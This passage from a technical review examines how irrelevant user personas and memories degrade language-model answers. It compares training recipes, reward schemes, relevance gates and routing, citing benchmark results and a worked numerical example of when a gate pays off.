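The experiment compares a model with the default persona to a model with no persona. No model received an irrelevant persona, so the experiment can't show whether replacing an irrelevant persona with the default would help, for example by giving the curry lover a better memory aid.

The comparison also changes two things at once for the trained models, because the baseline had no persona in its input and had never been trained on personas. Good or bad results with the default persona may therefore come from the training.

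A default persona isn't neutral either. These three describe what most annotators liked in the same collection that supplied the test questions, so they are relevant personas for a typical user. Some of the gain on BeaverTails may come from telling the model these preferences. A general-purpose assistant has no single collection to draw such descriptions from. A default that asks for multiple, diverse angles would also badly serve someone who wants a one-word answer.

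A proper test would start with questions whose personas are irrelevant. The persona-trained model would answer each question with the irrelevant persona, with the default persona and with no persona, and a persona-free model would answer it too. The scoring would check each answer for correctness and for irrelevant personal material, since ΔPQ would reward that material. The default would count as a rescue if it brought the persona-trained model close to the persona-free one. In actual use, the system would also need a relevance gate to recognize when a persona doesn't apply, so that the default can replace it.

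## Training a model to set a persona aside, and sending questions elsewhere

Balepur and colleagues suggested training models on irrelevant personas but didn't test the idea. Other researchers have since trained models this way, and some have built relevance gates, which decide whether a persona matters to a question. Sending questions to a default persona or a persona-free model would also require such a gate.

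### Building the training examples

The simplest recipe needs only a set of questions and a collection of personas, such as Persona Hub:

1. The model answers each question without a persona.
2. The developer discards the wrong answers, so that training doesn't reinforce them.
3. The developer pairs each remaining question with a random persona, which will usually be irrelevant.
4. The model learns to give its original answer when it sees the question and the persona together.

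The training target has to be a normal answer, because training a model to comment on the mismatch between the user and the question could encourage the kind of refusals that Akpinar and colleagues found.

With DPO, the developer can also show the model what to avoid. For the user who likes curry and wants to remember the word "venality", the chosen response would be the memory aid the model writes without a persona, and the rejected response would be the one about snake curry.

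If all the training personas were random, the model might learn to ignore every persona, so the data also need relevant ones. But if the relevant personas always share the question's topic and the irrelevant ones never do, the model could take a shortcut and just compare topics.

Personas that seem relevant but shouldn't change the answer, called near-misses, make this shortcut less useful. For example, a vegan who asks how many calories are in a gram of protein should get the same number as anyone else. Near-misses are harder to collect than random pairs because someone has to judge whether the answer should stay the same.

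Tests also need questions where personal information helps. *PersistBench* (2026), a benchmark of unwanted memory use, includes such questions because a model that ignored every memory would otherwise look perfectly safe.

### An early version with user feedback

In *RLVF*, Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024) used a similar method for feedback instead of personas. They wanted a model to learn a rule such as "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss" while still using emojis elsewhere.

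Their method, C3PO, uses three kinds of prompts for each piece of feedback. If the feedback is to answer Python coding questions with code only, they might be:

- *In-scope:* a request to write a queue class in Python. The feedback applies.
- *Near-scope:* a question about whether Python or Julia is more popular for language processing. The feedback seems to apply but doesn't.
- *Out-of-scope:* a question about when the Haitian revolution began.

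GPT-4 writes the first two kinds, and the third comes from an existing dataset. For in-scope prompts, the model revises its original response to follow the feedback, and DPO trains it to prefer the revision. For the other two kinds, the target is the original response. The full loss is:

L = L_DPO(in-scope) + λ₁ L_SFT(out-of-scope) + λ₂ L_SFT(near-scope)

The last two terms are supervised fine-tuning losses, which grow if the model becomes less likely to give its original responses. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much these terms count.

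The researchers tested C3PO with Mistral-7B on 100 pieces of feedback. In the table, the first score measures how much better the model followed the feedback where it applied. The second measures how much its behaviour changed where the feedback didn't apply, so lower is better. The overall score is the average of the first score and one minus the second.

| Method | Followed where it applied | Changed where it didn't | Overall |
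|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback in the prompt | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Feedback in the prompt, reasoning first | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| Fine-tuning, in-scope only | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| Fine-tuning, all three kinds | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.62 |
| DPO, in-scope only | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| C3PO | 0.56 | 0.15 | 0.71 |

DPO on in-scope prompts alone did worse overall than a model that ignored all feedback, which would score 0.5. The two fine-tuning rows show the risk of training a model to ignore too much. Adding the other prompts halved the unwanted changes, but the model also followed the feedback about a fifth less where it should have.

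C3PO achieved a better trade-off. Compared with putting the feedback in the prompt, it reduced unwanted changes by 70% but lost 17% of the wanted ones. A stricter version trained the model to match its original word probabilities on prompts the feedback didn't apply to, but this model followed the feedback much less.

C3PO doesn't directly solve the problem of personas, because it trains the model separately for each piece of feedback, while an assistant constantly has to judge personas from new users that it wasn't trained on. The scores also don't measure whether the answers were correct.

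### Two modes in one model

In *PersonaDual*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) trained a model with personas and tested it with irrelevant ones. The model, based on Qwen3-8B, starts each response with a marker that selects either a general mode or a personalized mode, and therefore whether to use the persona.

In the first stage of training, the model learned from 8,000 examples written by DeepSeek-R1. For the general-mode examples, DeepSeek-R1 was given only the question, as in the recipe above. Factual questions were supposed to get a personalized example only if the persona helped produce the right answer. Yet 4,549 of the 6,000 factual examples were personalized, even though personas usually lowered accuracy in the researchers' own tests.

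The second stage used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries several responses and becomes more likely to give those that earn a high reward. For each question and persona, the model wrote four responses in each mode. Every response then got an "advantage", a number that determines how much training encourages or discourages it:

A = (r − μ_own) + (μ_own − μ_other)

Here r is the reward for the response, μ_own is the average reward in the response's own mode, and μ_other is the average reward in the other mode. The two μ_own terms cancel, leaving A = r − μ_other. Each response's reward is therefore compared with the average reward in the other mode.

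Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and the model gets three of four right in general mode but only one of four in personalized mode. A correct general answer has an advantage of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, and a correct personalized answer has 1 − 0.75 = 0.25. The researchers doubled the advantage for the marker itself so the model would learn faster which mode to choose.

Half of the factual questions in this stage were paired with random personas from Persona Hub, and the other half with personas that GPT-4o had written to fit the question. The table shows average percent accuracy on five sets of factual, scientific and mathematical questions.

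| Model | Unrelated persona | Related persona |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 46.0 | 53.1 |
| Trained for personalization only | 45.1 | 50.3 |
| Trained for objective reasoning only | 52.7 | 55.9 |
| PersonaDual | 54.0 | 57.5 |

Without any persona, accuracy was 54.7%, so unrelated personas lowered PersonaDual's accuracy by less than one point. In a repeat with Llama 3.1 8B, the drop was also 0.8 points.

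Much of the improvement over the original model came from better general reasoning. The model trained only for objective reasoning also did well with unrelated personas, and PersonaDual beat it by just 1.3 points.

Training only for personalization made the model slightly worse. In a preliminary test, two other models trained for personalization lost about 7 points on TriviaQA when given unrelated personas, while two general models lost 2 to 3. This supports the suspicion that persona training makes models easier to distract, although the general models were also much larger.

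When the persona was irrelevant, PersonaDual's choice of mode made practically no difference. The trained model scored 54.0% when it could switch freely between modes, 54.0% when forced to use general mode for everything, and 53.9% when forced to use personalized mode. This suggests that PersonaDual's success doesn't come from choosing the right mode, which is the explanation Liu and colleagues give.

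A more likely explanation is that the model learned to answer correctly in either mode, because the second stage rewarded correct answers even when the persona was random. If so, developers may not need two modes and could train on irrelevant personas instead. With related personas, switching scored slightly higher (57.5%) than either mode alone (56.8%).

The unrelated personas in the test came from the same collection as those in training, and none were deliberately chosen to be almost relevant to the question. Words for occupations, such as "historian" and "professor", were among the best predictors of which mode the model chose. The model may therefore have learned to check whether the user's job fits the question, which wouldn't help with a true but misleading detail.

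### Rewarding restraint

Reinforcement learning can also reward a model for leaving out irrelevant personal details. *Towards Faithful and Controllable Personalization via Critique-Post-Edit Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a scoring guide that gives up to 5 points for personal touches that make the answer more valuable. A model loses 2 points for forcing in unrelated details and 3 to 5 for piling them up. It also loses a point for leaving out personal information it should have used, so ignoring every persona isn't the best strategy.

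A language model that applies such a guide may overrate personalized answers, because judge models rate personalization more highly than users do. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared answers to their past ChatGPT questions, written with and without their own memories. When the prompt told the model to use memories where appropriate, people preferred the answer without memories in 41.9% of cases and the one with them in 38.7%. When the prompt encouraged personalization wherever possible, the gap was wider, at 49.3% of cases to 34.6%.

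These weren't typical questions, since the researchers selected pairs where the memories had changed the answer substantially. Still, a judge model predicted people's clear preferences only 59.6% of the time. A reward model trained on such preferences did so 72.8% of the time. There may not be much room for improvement, because when ten of the participants repeated some comparisons three days later, they chose the same side for only 73.9% of their clear preferences.

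### Relevance gates

With a relevance gate, the assistant needs no retraining. Models marked far more attributes as relevant than human annotators did, so Zhang, Liu and August trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to match the annotators' majority vote.

In the table, precision is the share of accepted attributes that were relevant, and recall is the share of relevant attributes that the gate accepted.

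| Gate | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 26.7% | 94.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 33.4% | 81.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37.2% | 83.8% |
| Qwen3-4B after training | 61.1% | 67.4% |

Together with the reported accuracy, these figures imply that about 175 of every 1,000 attributes were relevant. Before training, Qwen3-4B accepted about 165 of these and about 450 irrelevant ones. After training, it accepted about 120 relevant and 75 irrelevant ones. The trained gate therefore blocks most irrelevant attributes, but also about a third of the relevant ones.

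The researchers tested this gate on irrelevant attributes, but only against human judgements of relevance. They didn't measure whether it made an assistant's answers more accurate. Even perfect selection might not help much. When models received exactly the attributes the annotators had selected, people rated 54.6% of the personalized responses as no better than generic ones.

One reason may be that relevant information can still have too much influence. *MemAdapter* (Ning, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tested questions with memories that were accurate and relevant. Accuracy fell from 96.0% without the memories to 77.3% with them, and every answer that went from right to wrong followed the memory. The percentages would fit a test of only 75 questions, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

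A yes-or-no gate can't fix this. If a user is a cardiologist, for example, the assistant can use more technical language, but it shouldn't recommend the treatment the user prefers when the patient's data favour another. Ning and colleagues have the model write an instruction for each memory, stating what that memory may and may not influence. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* similarly uses three levels, in which a memory should dominate the answer, may support it, or should be ignored. When a user orders food, the fact that they are vegetarian should dominate, and their liking for Sichuan cuisine may support the answer. When they check the weather, the assistant should ignore that liking.

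A still gentler option is to keep all the memories but sort them by area of life, such as work or health. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that this reduced the influence of memories from unrelated areas by 8.8% on average across seven models. According to Ning and colleagues, sorting did little to reduce models' tendency to agree too readily with the user.

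### Sending the question to a persona-free model

If the gate classifies the persona as irrelevant, the system can remove it and send the question to the same model. This should work for an ordinary assistant, which often gets questions without personas. If the model was always given a persona in training, a separate model trained without personas could be safer, but the developer would have to run two models.

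There seems to be no published test of sending questions to a separate persona-free model when the personas are irrelevant. The closest is a version of PersonaDual in which an external router chose the mode. With unrelated personas, the router chose personalized mode for 34.3% of the factual questions, and accuracy was 51.6%, compared with 54.0% when the model chose the mode itself. A version that relied on prompting chose personalized mode 62.0% of the time and scored 45.8%.

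Routing also treats the persona as a whole. If someone wants a dinner recipe, their diet matters but their job doesn't, and the router can only send both or neither. A model that doesn't see the persona can't correct the router's mistakes, such as withholding a child's age from a question about painkillers.

### Information that only looks unrelated

The main objection to training, gates and routing is that they all depend on recognizing which information is irrelevant. As the painkiller example shows, an answer may need information that looks unrelated to the question.

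Current systems do badly on *LUCid*, the benchmark in which the necessary facts are in old conversations about other topics. In one test, models had to pick the ten most relevant of 30 conversations. Picking at random would include a relevant one at least a third of the time. On the hardest questions, GPT-5.4-mini included one in 8.2% of cases and Qwen3.5 27B in 12.9%. The models favored the wrong conversations, which the researchers had chosen for their similarity to the question.

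Telling the models to look beyond similarity raised these figures to 12.3% and 34.9%. Even the better result is about what random picking would achieve.

Another test left out the selection step and measured how often the response suited the user. The table gives the percentages when the model had the question alone, or the question plus the user's side of all 50 conversations, only the relevant conversations, or a direct statement of the fact it needed.

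| Model | Question only | All conversations | Relevant conversations | Fact stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | 46.1 | 49.0 | 74.4 | 95.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46.9 | 49.3 | 78.2 | 95.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 47.4 | 51.4 | 70.5 | 94.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42.7 | 57.2 | 80.4 | 96.4 |

A generic answer suited the user almost half the time. Stating the fact roughly doubled the score, so wrongly blocking it would lose a large gain. But removing the gate would recover little of that gain, since giving the model full histories added only 2 to 15 points. Explicitly storing a few important facts, such as age and health conditions, and letting them past the gate more easily seems to work much better. However, these details also make an assistant sound intrusive when it brings them up needlessly.

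Most benchmarks would not reveal this problem. In three common personalization benchmarks, the relevant conversation was closer in meaning to the question than a randomly chosen other one between 91% and 99% of the time, so a gate that only compares topics would do well on them. The figure was only 51% for *LUCid* and 22% for its hardest questions.

The same bias can get into training data. PersonaDual's relevant personas were written to fit the question, and its irrelevant ones were random. A model trained this way could learn that a persona on another topic never matters.

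Random pairing can produce wrong labels. If a request for a workout routine is paired with the persona of an 80-year-old retired librarian, the recipe labels the persona irrelevant and trains the model to give her the standard routine. This is unlikely to matter for trivia questions, which have the same answer for everyone. For advice requests, someone would have to check the pairs, and should also add personas that look unrelated to the request but matter to the answer.

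### When a gate is worth having

Whether a gate helps depends on how often personas are relevant and how bad each kind of mistake is. The following numbers are invented to illustrate this.

Suppose a persona is relevant to a share p of questions. It improves the answer by G = 0.20 when it is relevant and makes it worse by L = 0.06 when it isn't, on a quality scale from 0 to 1. The gate lets through a share k = 80% of the useful personas and f = 10% of the useless ones. The average change in quality, compared with never using a persona, is:

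Always using the persona: pG − (1 − p)L

Using the gate: kpG − f(1 − p)L

If personas are relevant to 30% of questions, always using them gives a net gain of 0.3 × 0.20 − 0.7 × 0.06 = 0.018. The gate gives 0.8 × 0.060 − 0.1 × 0.042 = 0.044, more than twice as much.

| Policy | Relevant to 30% of questions | Relevant to 90% of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Always use the persona | 0.018 | 0.174 |
| Use the gate | 0.044 | 0.143 |
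| Never use the persona | 0 | 0 |

When personas are relevant to 90% of questions, the gate does worse than always using the persona, because it prevents little harm and still blocks a fifth of the useful personas. The two policies perform equally well when personas are relevant to about 57% of questions. A gate would therefore be better suited to a general assistant that gets many factual questions than to a meal planner, where the user's diet nearly always matters.

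A stricter gate isn't necessarily better. The gate that Zhang, Liu and August trained accepted 67% of relevant attributes and about 9% of irrelevant ones, while the untrained version accepted 94% and about 55%. If they treated whole personas the same way, the net gain in the 30% case would be 0.037 with the trained gate and 0.033 with the untrained one. The gains are close because rejecting a useful persona loses more than three times as much here as accepting a useless one.

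The calculation also assumes that the personas the gate misses are no more valuable than the ones it lets through. *LUCid* gives reason to doubt this, since facts such as age can look unrelated and still be essential. Suppose each persona in the missed fifth would have improved the answer by 0.60 and each of the others by 0.10, which keeps the average at 0.20. The gate's benefit in the 30% case then falls from 0.044 to 0.020, barely more than the benefit of always using the persona.

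If a gate can estimate how likely a persona is to be relevant, it should let the persona through when that probability is above L / (G + L), which is 23% in this example. The threshold should be lower when a relevant persona would improve the answer more. If knowing the user's age would improve an answer about painkillers by 1.00 instead of 0.20, the threshold falls to about 6%.

*Learning Personalized Memory Gating from Delayed One-Sided Feedback* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2026) derives a similar rule for deciding which facts about a user to store. It also points out that learning from experience is difficult here, because feedback shows whether a stored fact was useful but not whether a discarded one would have been. A relevance gate has the same problem, because nobody sees the better answer that a blocked persona would have produced. The paper's method stores uncertain facts to find out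 whether they are useful. A relevance gate could similarly let a doubtful persona through occasionally and check whether the answer improves, at least where a worse answer would do little harm.
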